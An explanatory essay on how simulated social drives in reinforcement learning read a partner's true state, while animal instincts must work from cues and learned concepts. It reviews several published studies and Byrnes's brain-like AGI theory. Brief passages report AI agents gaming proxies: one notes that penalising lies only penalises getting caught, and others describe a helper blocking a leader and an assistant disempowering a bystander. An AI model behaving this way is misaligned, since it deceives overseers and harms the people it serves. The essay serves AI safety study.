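# Simulated social drives that read the true state, and innate drives that must read learned concepts

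## What a social drive can be computed from

A social drive is a built-in tendency to find something about other individuals pleasant or unpleasant in itself, such as their company, their approval or their suffering. Humans and other animals that live in groups have several. Researchers often study how such drives shape behaviour by putting learning agents in a small simulated world and rewarding each agent according to how its neighbours fare. This reward takes only a line or two of code, because the simulator already stores every neighbour's health, energy and position as numbers. Animals don't have access to such numbers, so a child whose friend is hurt must rely on the sight of a face, the sound of crying, and whatever the child has learned so far about friends and injuries. A simulation that computes the reward from the stored numbers leaves out this perception and learning, and it is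 an open question how much that matters.

### Reinforcement learning

Such simulations usually use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe its parts in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook on the subject. Two simulated animals living in a few connected rooms can illustrate these parts. One is the agent, the program that learns. The other is its partner, which sometimes injures itself and may then cry, limp or go quiet. The agent can walk about, carry things to the partner, or ignore it.

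Time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives some information about its surroundings and picks an action. One step later it receives a single number, the reward, along with fresh information. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. In a later chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto write this target, in the simplest case, as a plain sum:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$$

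Here each $R$ is the reward at one step and $T$ is the last step.

The policy is the learned rule by which the agent chooses actions, for instance "go to the next room if you hear a cry from there". The value function is the agent's forecast of how much reward will follow from a given situation, which can differ from the immediate reward. For example, walking away from an injured partner to fetch a bandage brings no relief yet, but the situation has a high value because relief usually follows. Some agents also learn a model of how their surroundings behave, called a world model, which lets them try out a plan before acting on it.

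Sutton and Barto use "state" informally for whatever information the agent has about its environment, and they mostly set aside the question of how the agent gets it. This causes no problem for a chess program, since the whole board is visible, but it does when the agent's partner is behind a wall. The true state is what holds in the world or the simulator, such as the partner's level of distress, whether or not the agent can sense it. An observation is what reaches the agent's senses. The policy can use only observations and what the agent remembers and infers from them, but the programmer can write a reward function that reads the true state directly.

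The standard reinforcement learning formalism does not require the reward to depend on anything the agent can perceive. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, researchers teach a robot to walk by rewarding it in proportion to its forward motion. A camera on the laboratory ceiling could measure that motion just as well as a sensor in the robot. Sutton and Barto grant that real bodies presumably compute their own rewards internally, but they count this computation as part of the environment because the agent cannot change it at will. This is sensible, since the reward defines the task, and an agent that could set its own reward would have no task left.

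The issue doesn't arise in the examples that open their book, because each agent can sense directly how well it is doing. A gazelle calf can tell when it has fallen over, but nobody can sense another's pain directly.

### Innate drives as reward functions

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, traces the components of the brain's reward function to innate drives in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, a post he last revised in January 2026. An innate drive, in this sense, is a built-in rule that turns some input into reward. Such drives are ultimately why some things are attractive or aversive in themselves. People instead acquire a goal such as getting out of debt through a long interplay between their drives and what they have learned about money.

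The reward rule strongly affects what an agent learns to do. Byrnes illustrates this in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) with the game-playing program AlphaZero. If it gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at Reversi, training makes it better and better at winning. If the two signs are swapped and the rest of the code stays the same, it becomes expert at losing, which is a different game. Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will nevertheless probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

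Sutton and Barto advise rewarding the outcome you want, not the steps you expect to lead there. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Similarly, an engineer who wants an agent to relieve its partner's distress should reward relief rather than silence, since a partner can be silent for bad reasons. A competent programmer will therefore compute the reward from the partner's stored distress value, which is the right engineering choice. That choice becomes questionable when the agent is also meant to model an animal with a social instinct, because an instinct has to be computed from information the animal has.

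### Three possible inputs

Suppose a simple drive makes the partner's distress unpleasant for the agent. Let $d_t$ be the partner's distress at time $t$, from 0 (calm) to 1 (the worst possible), and let $w$ be the strength of the drive. The programmer can compute the reward from the true state, from an innate cue, or from a learned reading.

A reward computed from the true state is $r_t = -w\,d_t$, where $d_t$ is the partner's distress. The simulator reads $d_t$ directly and penalizes the agent in proportion to it. If the agent's own senses do not supply $d_t$, this is a true-state reward, and it uses privileged information about the partner's condition.

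An innate cue is a simple detector that works on raw sensory input. The reward becomes $r_t = -w\,c(o_t)$, where $o_t$ is the current observation and $c$ is a test fixed before any learning starts. For example, $c$ might return 1 for sounds with the pitch and rhythm of a cry and 0 for everything else. Byrnes says humans react innately to the sound of screaming, and in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he lists faces, gait and voices as further built-in signs that another person is present.

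A learned reading is an estimate of the partner's condition based on the agent's world model. The reward is $r_t = -w\,\hat d_t$, where $\hat d_t = h(z_t)$ is the estimated distress. Here $z_t$ is the world model's activity, given everything the agent has seen and heard so far, and the link $h$ turns part of that activity into the estimate. That part is a learned concept, a pattern that stands for something like "my partner is in pain". The reading error is $\hat d_t - d_t$.

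The three rewards agree when an injured partner cries in the same room. They part company elsewhere:

| Situation | True-state reward | Reward from an innate cue | Reward from a learned reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner injured and crying nearby | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty, if the agent understands the cry |
| Partner injured, silent, behind a wall | Penalty | None | Penalty, if the agent has worked out what happened |
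| Partner well, a recording of a cry plays | None | Penalty | None, if the agent knows about recordings |
| Partner well, but the agent believes it is injured | None | None, without a cry | Penalty |

Human sympathy seems to belong at least partly in the last column. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes points out that people feel for a friend when they merely believe that the friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. He gives the simpler example of a spider. Evolution can equip a brain with a detector for a big spider in the field of view, but not for one that is nearby and out of sight, because no pattern of light on the eye corresponds to that situation. If the detector alone produced the bad feeling, a frightened person could close their eyes and feel fine. This argument rests on everyday experience rather than experiment, but the experience is hard to dispute. People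 are upset by news of a friend's accident over the telephone, even though they can't see the friend.

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the outside world and visible behaviour, and contrasts such rewards with ones that depend on what the agent is thinking. A true-state reward is clearly behaviorist, and a reward from an innate cue is close enough to count. A reward from a learned reading depends on the agent's thoughts. Byrnes says that almost every reward function in the technical literature is behaviorist, with curiosity bonuses among the exceptions.

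### The path from condition to reward

For an animal, or for a machine built on the same plan, another's distress has a long way to travel before it can affect behaviour:

1. The partner's condition changes. It has injured a leg, say, and $d_t$ goes up.
2. The condition produces outward signs, such as a cry or a limp. It may also produce none.
3. Some of the signs reach the agent's senses, if the partner is close enough and nothing is in the way.
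4. The agent's world model makes something of what the senses deliver, and the learned concept "my partner is in pain" becomes active.
5. An innate circuit responds to that concept. It can do so only if attachment has taken place, the process by which an innate drive comes to respond to a particular learned concept.
6. The circuit issues a reward, here a negative one.
7. The reward changes the policy, so that the agent becomes more likely to do whatever has relieved the partner before.

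A true-state reward is computed directly from the partner's condition. The agent still uses signs, senses and concepts to find its partner and learn what helps, but they do not affect whether the partner's distress changes its reward. If the partner is injured in a distant room, the agent is penalized even when nothing in its observations explains the penalty. A person who was unaware of the injury would feel nothing in response to it.

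A reward computed from an innate cue relies on signs the agent can sense, without using a learned concept. This design is realistic for a newborn, but it doesn't explain well why an adult worries about a friend's silence.

### Two subsystems in the brain

Byrnes's division of the brain explains why it is hard for an innate circuit to read a learned concept. What he calls the Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It learns from scratch, so its outputs are useless at first and improve with experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that the genome specifies. It runs reflexes and sends the Learning Subsystem its rewards.

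The cortex and the brainstem each have their own sensory processing. A mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird of prey, and Byrnes argues that the detector for this shape must be outside the visual cortex. The cortex may well learn to represent such shapes, but which neurons do so depends on the individual mouse's experience, so the genome cannot specify a connection from those neurons to the circuit for running away. It can specify one from the superior colliculus, a second, cruder visual system in the mammalian brainstem.

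A crude detector is enough for birds, but for a concept like "my partner is in pain" there is no obvious substitute for the cortex. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes describes the human world model as an unlabeled data structure, probably several gigabytes in size. Somewhere in it is the pattern for a particular friend's suffering, and an innate circuit has to respond to that pattern and not to the millions of other patterns around it. Saying that the brain learns the connection doesn't solve the problem, because learning needs a signal for when the answer is right, and one must then explain how the brain computes that signal. Byrnes proposes that supervised learners, which he calls short-term predictors, link learned concepts to innate reactions.

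Byrnes's theory resembles in outline the discredited "triune brain" theory, in which evolution stacked a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one. Byrnes acknowledges the likeness but rejects that evolutionary story, because he thinks the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems. A researcher who explains his theory in the magazine Asterisk cites a 2023 paper in *Nature* in which Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had put its species-specific instructions there, but it doesn't show how any instruction gets connected to a learned concept. The researcher is sympathetic to the theory but calls it far from validated in its details.

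Byrnes admits that a critic could take the grounding problem as a reason to drop the premise that the cortex learns from scratch. If some social concepts came with fixed locations in the cortex, it would be easier to connect an innate drive to them. But on any theory of the brain, the drive could still respond to a partner's distress only through outward signs that the senses pick up.

### Why anyone simulates social instincts

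Interest in this subject comes largely from AI safety. Byrnes expects that developers will eventually build what he calls brain-like AGI, a general artificial intelligence with algorithms similar to the brain's. Such a system would need a reward function, and he sees no reason why it would include anything like compassion unless researchers first worked out how human social instincts operate and then persuaded developers to include them. He takes the fact that humans are at least sometimes kind as evidence that suitable reward functions exist. He has worked for years on what human social instincts compute, most recently in the May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*.

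The obvious way to test such a proposal is in a toy world, since nobody would want to try it first in a powerful machine. A small group of programmers from Hamburg answered Byrnes's call this way. They collected more than 60 candidate instincts, wrote a simple simulated environment, and hoped to show that a handful of instincts could produce prosocial behaviour in groups of agents. Others have suggested having a computer search through many reward functions in simulation and keep the good ones. Byrnes doubts this approach. He argues that if every reward function in the range leads to bad behaviour, searching it efficiently won't help, and theory has to find a better range first. He accepts that trial and error will be necessary for settings such as the strength of each drive. Even then, an AI that behaves well in the test world might be compassionate towards other AIs and indifferent to people.

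Byrnes observes that a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying are in practice the same, because the reward function can only respond to lies that come to light. In a simulator, the programmer can compare an agent's messages with the stored facts and penalise every falsehood, and the resulting agent may well become honest. Outside the simulator there are no stored facts to check, so only the penalty for getting caught remains. Similarly, a simulated agent penalised for every unit of its partner's suffering may learn to be an excellent companion, but it is unclear what its success shows about an agent whose drive has to work from cries, faces and its own fallible idea of how the partner feels.

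## What published simulations give the reward directly

To reward an agent for its partner's welfare, a programmer needs more than a number for that welfare. The programmer also has to specify which object in the world is the partner, keep the number available when the partner walks behind a wall, and choose how to weigh the partner's losses against the agent's own. Most published simulations of social drives take all of this from the program itself. A design can supply one kind of information and leave the agent to learn another, so it helps to keep four kinds apart:

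1. Which objects count as agents. The simulator has a list of them, so the reward never treats a rock as a partner or overlooks a stranger.
2. The value of the hidden variable, such as the partner's distress, its energy or its own reward.
3. Coverage when the partner is out of sight.
4. The scale on which the partner's gains and harms count, for example that an apple is worth as much to the partner as to the agent.

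### Rewards that read everyone else's rewards

The most direct design makes one agent's reward depend on what the others earn. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a dislike of unequal outcomes, using a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed for simple one-off games. With $N$ players, player $i$ receives at time $t$

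$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j^t-e_i^t,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i^t-e_j^t,0)$$

Here $r_i^t$ is the player's own reward from the game, and $e_j^t$ is a running total of player $j$'s rewards in which older ones gradually fade. Without the running total, whoever ate last would look rich for a single step. The $\alpha$ term penalizes having less than others, as a crude model of envy, and the $\beta$ term penalizes having more, as a crude model of guilt. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. With these values, if one of five players has a running total of 3 and the other four have 1 each, the guilt term subtracts 0.1 from the rich player's reward and the envy term subtracts 2.5 from each poor player's.

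The drive was tested in two five-player games in which every apple is worth 1. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so taking too many stops them from growing back. Players can also fine each other, which takes 1 from the player who imposes the fine and 50 from the target. Agents without the drive did badly in both games. In Cleanup, when all five agents were guilty, two regularly cleaned and the group earned far more. In Harvest, a single envious agent out of five could keep the harvest sustainable by fining those who took too much, although the fines destroyed a lot of reward.

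In Hughes and colleagues' simulation, each agent sees a 15×15 window around itself and also receives every player's smoothed reward at every step. The numbers used to compute the reward are therefore among the agent's inputs, so strictly speaking the reward isn't privileged. But no animal can directly sense the recent rewards of everyone in its group, including members it can't see.

The gauge also responds without delay. When Hughes and colleagues artificially delayed the social part of the reward, its benefit disappeared. They did this to show that the drive works by giving early warning of long-term trouble. But an animal that has to infer its neighbour's good fortune from indirect signs will often find out late, and I expect a drive based on such inferences to lose some of the benefit for the same reason.

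Hughes and colleagues did not compare their agents with ones that maximize the group's total reward, partly because a realistic agent may not have access to that total. This objection seems to apply to their own formula too, since it needs every player's reward separately. They acknowledge that guilty agents are easy to exploit, so guilt produced cooperation only when the whole group had it. They also note that the agents respond to outcomes rather than predictions, which is a known problem in environments with a lot of chance.

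McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used a different formula with much the same inputs. They borrowed the idea of social value orientation from psychology, where it means a person's preferred split of benefits between self and others. The agent's reward is

$$U_i = r_i - w\,\lvert\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta\rvert, \qquad \theta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

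where $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other group members, $\theta^{\text{SVO}}$ is the split the agent prefers, expressed as an angle, and $w$ is the strength of the preference. An agent with a target of 0° wants everything for itself, one with 45° wants equal shares, and one with 90° wants everything to go to the others. The angle depends only on the ratio, so a group in which everyone gets one apple looks the same as a group in which everyone gets a hundred. This makes it a drive about shares, and it is a poor model of concern for somebody who is starving alongside you.

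McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup and a variant of Harvest. The policy again sees only a 15×15 window, while the reward includes all five players wherever they are. Average collective returns were as follows:

| Population | Harvest variant | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All selfish (0°) | 587.6 | −9.9 |
| All altruistic (90°) | 1,552.7 | 563.8 |
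| Mixed, average 75° | 1,167.9 | 1,938.5 |

The purely altruistic populations look good in the Harvest variant except in how evenly they shared the apples. On a scale where 1 means equal shares, they scored 0.29, against 0.76 for the mixed populations. Most of the altruists served the group, while a few specialized in eating, against their own preferences. A perfectly accurate reading of everyone's reward therefore didn't guarantee a good result for everyone. A follow-up, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), again makes the social reward a function of the other agents' rewards.

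### A partner's payoffs from a known table

A more recent design separates predicting a partner from caring about it. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, had pairs of agents play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Active inference is a theory in which agents choose actions that minimize a quantity called expected free energy, but the social part of the calculation here is ordinary payoff arithmetic:

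$$G_{\text{social}}(a) = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{self}}(a) + \lambda\,G_{\text{other}}(a)$$

Each $G$ on the right is an expected payoff with its sign reversed, so lower is better. The number $\lambda$ is the weight the agent gives to its partner, from 0 to 1.

The agent has to predict its partner's next move, and in one version it also estimates how much its partner cares about the agent. But it sees both players' moves without error after every round, and it gets the partner's payoffs from the same table as its own, so it never has to find out what its partner likes.

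Much of the agents' cooperation follows from the payoff table. Suppose an agent looks one round ahead and its partner cooperates with probability $p$. By cooperating, the agent gives up $p+1$ points on average and its partner gains $4-p$. Ignoring any bonus for learning about the partner, the agent should cooperate when $\lambda(4-p) > (1-\lambda)(p+1)$, which simplifies to $\lambda > (p+1)/5$. The threshold is therefore 0.2 if the partner is certain to defect and 0.4 if it is certain to cooperate. In the simulations, pairs with equal $\lambda$ cooperated in half the rounds at about $\lambda = 0.40$ and in more than 80 per cent by $\lambda = 0.50$.

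If the agent thought its partner's payoffs were half as large as they are, the threshold for cooperating with a partner certain to cooperate would rise from 0.40 to about 0.57. An agent with $\lambda = 0.5$ would then defect, even though it cared as much as before and predicted its partner perfectly. The published thresholds depend on the correct payoff scale, which the researchers supplied.

The most useful finding for social drives is that prediction alone did not lead to cooperation. Agents with $\lambda = 0$ kept defecting even when they could learn about their opponents. An agent that cared about its partner ($\lambda = 0.6$) kept cooperating even when the partner did not care about it ($\lambda = 0$), and fell behind by 5 points per round. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that they set $\lambda$ themselves rather than deriving it from the agent's needs, and that their model leaves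 out emotional contagion.

### Rewards for giving another agent more choice

All of these designs require the partner's rewards or payoffs, which are hard to get when the partner is a person with unknown goals. One way around this is to reward the agent for increasing the number of things its partner could do. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used the reward

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

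where $R_{\text{original}}$ covers matters such as avoiding collisions, $c$ is a weight, and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$ is the person's empowerment. Empowerment measures how much control someone's actions give them over what happens next. In a small grid, Du and colleagues estimated it by simulating 1,000 possible futures and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states.

Their test had a simulated human trapped by blocks too heavy for it to move. The helper could move the blocks but had no information about the human's goal. With the human walled in at the centre of the grid, the helper succeeded in all 100 trials, and the human took 4.8 steps on average to reach its goal. A rival helper that tried to infer the goal from a short list always succeeded when the list included the true goal, and was faster, at 2.57 steps. When the true goal was missing from the list, the rival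 succeeded in 55 per cent of trials, and some of its failures came from putting a block on the goal. A helper that uses empowerment therefore doesn't need to be given the goal, but it is slower than a rival whose list includes it. It still needs information about which object is the human and how the human can move.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, object that Du's method needs privileged access to a simulator. They wanted a helper that could learn from observation alone, and proposed three measures of how much choice another agent, the leader, has. The first counts the states the leader can reach within $n$ steps. The second is the entropy of the leader's future state, which is large when many outcomes are about equally likely. The third and cheapest is the entropy of the leader's next action:

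$$IC_L(s) = H\big(\pi_L(a \mid s)\big)$$

where $\pi_L$ is the leader's policy. A leader waiting beside an apple for help has one sensible action and so a low score, while a leader with several apples to choose from has a high one.

In principle, a helper could estimate all three by watching. In the two larger experiments, however, Franzmeyer and colleagues computed the reward directly from the leader's policy. They explain that they wanted to judge the method separately from the quality of any estimator. That is a sensible way to run an experiment, but it sets the reading error to zero by design. It also uses a variable that no observer ever sees, since an observer sees only what the leader does and not the probability of each action the leader might have taken.

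The measure of choice tracks success. In a foraging game where two agents must stand on either side of an apple to collect it, a leader with a cooperative partner had 55.3 per cent of the maximum possible choice and earned 94.3 per cent of the available reward. With a randomly acting partner, these figures fell to 19.1 and 4.0 per cent. A helper trained to increase the leader's choice did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward.

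Rewarding a helper for how much choice the leader has can also go wrong when that choice is measured perfectly. In one small grid used by Franzmeyer and colleagues, the leader's apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor. One version of the helper, with a short look-ahead, stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because the leader would have had little choice inside the corridor. The helper stayed out of the way when they gave it a longer look-ahead and more weight on the future. They say their measure is not strictly guaranteed to serve the other agent's real reward.

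What a helper of this kind does also depends heavily on whom the designer chooses for it to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant trained to help one user can take options away from a bystander. In the paper's example, the bystander's different actions would normally lead to different futures, but they all lead to the same one after the assistant acts. The assistant's objective covered only the user, so training did not penalize this.

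### Empathic DQN

Of these designs, the one in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) is closest to how a person might sympathize. The agent in effect estimates how good its own prospects would be in the other's position, rather than receiving a number for the other's welfare. The design was loosely inspired by the golden rule and by the way people fear for somebody on a tightrope because they would be afraid up there themselves.

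A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that learns to estimate the long-run reward of each possible action in a given state. Empathic DQN trains two of them. The first, $Q$, learns in the ordinary way from the agent's own reward, so its target after each step is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The second network, $Q_{\text{emp}}$, chooses the agent's actions. To train it, the program locates the other agent and constructs a state $s^{\text{emp}}$ in which the two have swapped places. It then uses the first network to evaluate that state and mixes the two values:

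$$y_{\text{emp}} = \beta\,y + (1-\beta)\,\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s^{\text{emp}}, a')$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how selfish the agent is. At 1 the agent is an ordinary DQN, and as $\beta$ approaches 0 its target comes to depend only on its estimate of the other's prospects. Suppose the agent's own prospects are worth 40, but it would expect only 10, after discounting, in the other's position. The target is 25 with $\beta = 0.5$ and 17.5 with $\beta = 0.25$, so actions that put the other in that position become less attractive.

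In the first experiment, a robot shares a grid with a cat that moves at random. When they collide, the one that was above or to the right harms the other. The robot gets 1 point for every step it survives, up to 500 steps. The episode ends if the robot is harmed, but a harmed cat only leaves the grid. The robot's own reward includes no penalty for harming the cat, and the robot benefits from doing so because the cat is the only danger.

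As Bussmann and colleagues lowered the selfishness weight, the robot harmed the cat less often. It also learned more slowly and survived less well, because it had to keep living with a dangerous cat, though the less selfish robots eventually learned to survive without harming it. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary DQN with a hard-coded penalty of 100 for harming the cat, which also reduced the harm. This penalty is the simplest form of true-state reward, but it requires a designer to think of each harm in advance. Empathic DQN can apply to others what the robot has learned about dangers to itself, so in principle it also covers harms that nobody listed.

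The robot sees only the 5×5 area around itself, but the program builds the swapped state, including the view the robot would have from the cat's position, even when the cat is outside that area. Bussmann and colleagues note that this "requires omniscience" and leave more realistic settings to future work. They also describe the mechanism for swapping places as ad hoc and the requirement as onerous. They suggest that object detection could eventually find the other agents and that a learned world model could generate the swapped view.

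Another problem with the formula is that the maximum over $a'$ values the cat's position as if the cat would make the robot's best move from there. The cat moves at random, so its prospects are probably worse than estimated. People can make the same mistake when they imagine themselves in someone else's place, because the other person may be less skilled or more frightened than they are.

The second experiment has a robot, a human who moves at random, and nine batteries. Each agent's first battery is worth 1.0, its second 0.9, its third 0.8 and so on, so a battery is worth more to whoever has fewer. A purely selfish robot hoarded the batteries. Robots with $\beta = 0.5$ produced the most equal division, and at 0.25 the robot ended up with less than the human. Bussmann and colleagues compared these robots with an ordinary DQN whose reward they multiplied by the current equality of the division,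 which requires the human's exact earnings to calculate.

Empathic DQN doesn't read those earnings, but it gets information that is nearly as good, because the grid the robot observes represents the human by the number of batteries the human has collected. The swap also relies on batteries losing value for humans in the same way as for robots, which is true in this world because the designers made it true. Bussmann and colleagues point out that this assumption would often fail elsewhere. A robot may get a reward for plugging itself into the wall, but a cat would not, and people disagree about whether the same food is delicious or disgusting. They propose letting the other agent signal when something has hurt it, so that the learner can find out where its sympathy goes wrong.

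### What became of aintelope

Unlike these projects, aintelope set out to test Byrnes's theory. A Hamburg group announced it in the 2022 post *Brain-like AGI project aintelope*, and volunteers did all the work until September 2023. According to *aintelope project update*, they spent that year on a simulated savanna, on agents with several instincts, and on cleaning up their code. In the interview *Humans of AI Safety with Gunnar Zarncke*, the project's managing director says that the team started with its own experiments but later decided to focus on tools that other researchers could use to test their agents.

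*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024, last revised November 2025), by a member of the team, is the main publication from this work and presents a set of test worlds. In most of the tests, a single agent must keep its food and water within healthy limits or avoid exhausting a resource. Food Sharing, the test that bears directly on social drives, puts two agents in a world with one food tile, where only one can eat at a time. An agent earns a cooperation score whenever the other agent actually eats. It also scores for its own meals and loses points for hunger and movement.

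The environment calculates the cooperation score from eating events. As Pihlakas describes it, the score doesn't depend on how hungry the other agent is, and the agent doesn't have to recognize a companion or notice that the companion has eaten. This is a reasonable way to test whether an algorithm can learn to share, but it leaves out how an innate circuit finds the right learned concept.

Learning was difficult even with the score supplied. When the layout of the world changed between episodes, an agent following handwritten rules averaged 41.50 and a randomly acting one −87.45. The best trained reinforcement learning agent reached only −81.79 after about a million steps. OpenAI's small language model GPT-4o-mini scored 11.35, though Pihlakas could afford only one trial. With a fixed layout, the best trained agents did much better, scoring −3.64. These totals combine hunger, food, movement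 and cooperation, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall came from a failure to share. Still, the results suggest that an agent can have plenty to learn even when its reward reads the true state.

### What each design supplies

The designs differ most in how they obtain the hidden variable. Some read it from the program, while Du and Bussmann replace it with an estimate. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) goes further in one version, where an agent learns to decode its partner's energy from emotional displays. In every study in the table, the designer decides in advance which objects count as agents.

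| Study | Which objects count as agents | Value of the hidden variable | Coverage out of sight | Scale of gains and harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | All five players, from the program | Every player's smoothed reward | Complete | Apples and fines count the same for all; researchers set envy and guilt |
| McKee and colleagues | All five players, from the program | Every player's reward | Complete | Apples and fines count the same for all; researchers set the preferred split |
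| Albarracin and colleagues | One known opponent | Payoffs from a known table; the agent predicts only behaviour | Not an issue, as both moves are visible | Same payoff table for both; researchers set $\lambda$ |
| Du and colleagues, grid experiment | One designated human | Estimate from simulated futures | Not an issue, as the helper sees the human and the blocks | More reachable states always count as better |
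| Franzmeyer and colleagues, foraging and tag | One designated leader | The leader's exact action probabilities | Not an issue, as the helper sees all agents | More choice always counts as better |
| Bussmann and colleagues | One other agent, which the program locates | The robot's own value estimate in the other's place; the human's battery count is visible | Complete, through the swapped state | The robot's own rewards, applied unchanged to the other |
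| Pihlakas, Food Sharing | The one other agent | The event of eating, from the environment | Complete | Every meal counts, whether or not the other is hungry |

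## How a brain could connect an innate circuit to a learned concept

In all these simulations, a programmer specified in the code which variable the social reward depends on. Evolution can't do that for a learned concept, because the neurons that come to represent a friend's pain differ from one child to the next. Byrnes treats this as a case of the symbol grounding problem, the difficulty of connecting symbols to the things they stand for.

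The genome has some control over which inputs reach which regions of the cortex. Some regions get their input mainly from the eyes and others mainly from the ears, so an innate circuit could respond to patterns in sounds and ignore patterns in sights. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes argues that this control is much too coarse. Hearing that one acquaintance finds you attractive may feel completely different from hearing it about another, even though both are the same kind of data.

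Learning has to make the finer connections, and Byrnes proposes that crude innate detectors supply the training signal. These detectors make many mistakes, but they are right often enough to train something more accurate.

### Predictors trained on innate cues

Fear of spiders is a simpler example than any social drive. A detector in the brainstem responds to small things that skitter, so it also responds to centipedes and misses a spider that sits still. Byrnes is confident that nearly all animals have similar detectors for members of their own species (conspecifics), because nearly all have innate ways of mating, fighting or parenting that they reserve for conspecifics. He proposes that in humans the detectors for faces, voices, gait and so on all switch on a shared signal in the Steering Subsystem that he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag.

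The detector then trains a short-term predictor. This learner takes the current activity of the world model, $z_t$, and produces an output, $p_t$. It then compares the output with the correct answer, $s_t$, which is 1 if the detector fired and 0 if it didn't. Byrnes specifies the error as the correct answer minus the output. The simplest standard rule that uses this error is

$$p_t = v\cdot z_t, \qquad v \leftarrow v + \eta_t\,(s_t - p_t)\,z_t$$

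where $v$ is a set of connection strengths and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. Suppose that only the concept "spider" is active, with strength 1, and that $\eta_t$ is 0.2. After ten sightings the predictor's output has climbed from 0 to 0.89. If somebody now says that there is a spider behind you, the detector does nothing, but the concept becomes active and the output is 0.89 again. In Byrnes's theory, this output can itself set off the reaction that the predictor learned to predict. In the same way, the flag for conspecifics can come on when you think about a friend in another city.

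This rule goes wrong if it runs all the time. A person who is daydreaming when a spider appears would learn to be alarmed by the daydream. And every time they thought about spiders with none in view, the output would fall. Five such thoughts would lower it from 0.89 to 0.29.

Byrnes proposes that the brainstem solves this by controlling both attention and the learning rate. When the detector fires, it triggers a reflex that turns the eyes towards the spider and forces attention onto what they see. The daydream stops, and the cortex starts modelling the spider. The learning rate is above zero only while attention is on current sensory input, so imagination can use the predictor without changing it. Byrnes doesn't know how the brain adjusts the learning rate. He suggests that the error signal may drop to zero, or that a separate chemical signal, perhaps acetylcholine, turns learning on and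 off.

### Reading someone else's feelings

The flag indicates that a person is present or in mind, but not how that person feels. A scream detector would supply that information in some cases. For the rest, Byrnes relies on the learner's own feelings, the only ones for which the Steering Subsystem always has the correct answer.

Suppose your boss makes you tense. One predictor takes visual concepts as input and learns that you are about to be tense when she walks towards you. A second predictor takes concepts of bodily feeling as input and learns only while you are paying attention to your own body. It learns that the concept of feeling tense goes with actually being tense. This turns an unlabelled pattern in the cortex into a signal on a fixed line, which an innate circuit can use.

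Byrnes proposes that when the flag comes on, your attention to your own body lapses for a fraction of a second. Your concepts of bodily feeling can then settle into whatever best fits what else the cortex is modelling, which at that moment is your boss. If she seems tense, your concept of tension becomes active and the second predictor responds to it. Because the flag is on, the innate circuit can treat the result as her feeling and not yours. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. He concedes that the name may be too grand, since the process needs only a learned association between her and the concept of stress.

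Learning in the second predictor has to stop during these moments. You are usually not in pain when you watch a friend get hurt, so the predictor's response would count as an error, and learning would gradually remove your sympathy. With a learning rate of 0.2, an initial output of 0.8 would fall below 0.1 after ten such occasions.

Bussmann and colleagues' Empathic DQN also applies what an agent has learned about itself to somebody else, but the program constructs the other's point of view. In Byrnes's theory the world model has to do this, and he doesn't explain in much detail how it comes to use one concept for a person's own feelings and someone else's. This is fairly easy to explain for some signs of feeling, such as crying, because a child in pain hears itself cry and could link the sound to the feeling. Facial expressions are harder to explain this way because a child can't see its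 own face.

Byrnes also concludes from the theory that social instincts can respond directly only to what others seem to feel, not to what they see or think. The Steering Subsystem has signals for pain, temperature and arousal but none for saxophones, so it cannot use the information that your friend is looking at one. If he is right, the brain has no direct counterpart to a reward that depends on a partner's points in a game, and a social instinct could respond only to how the partner seems to feel about the points.

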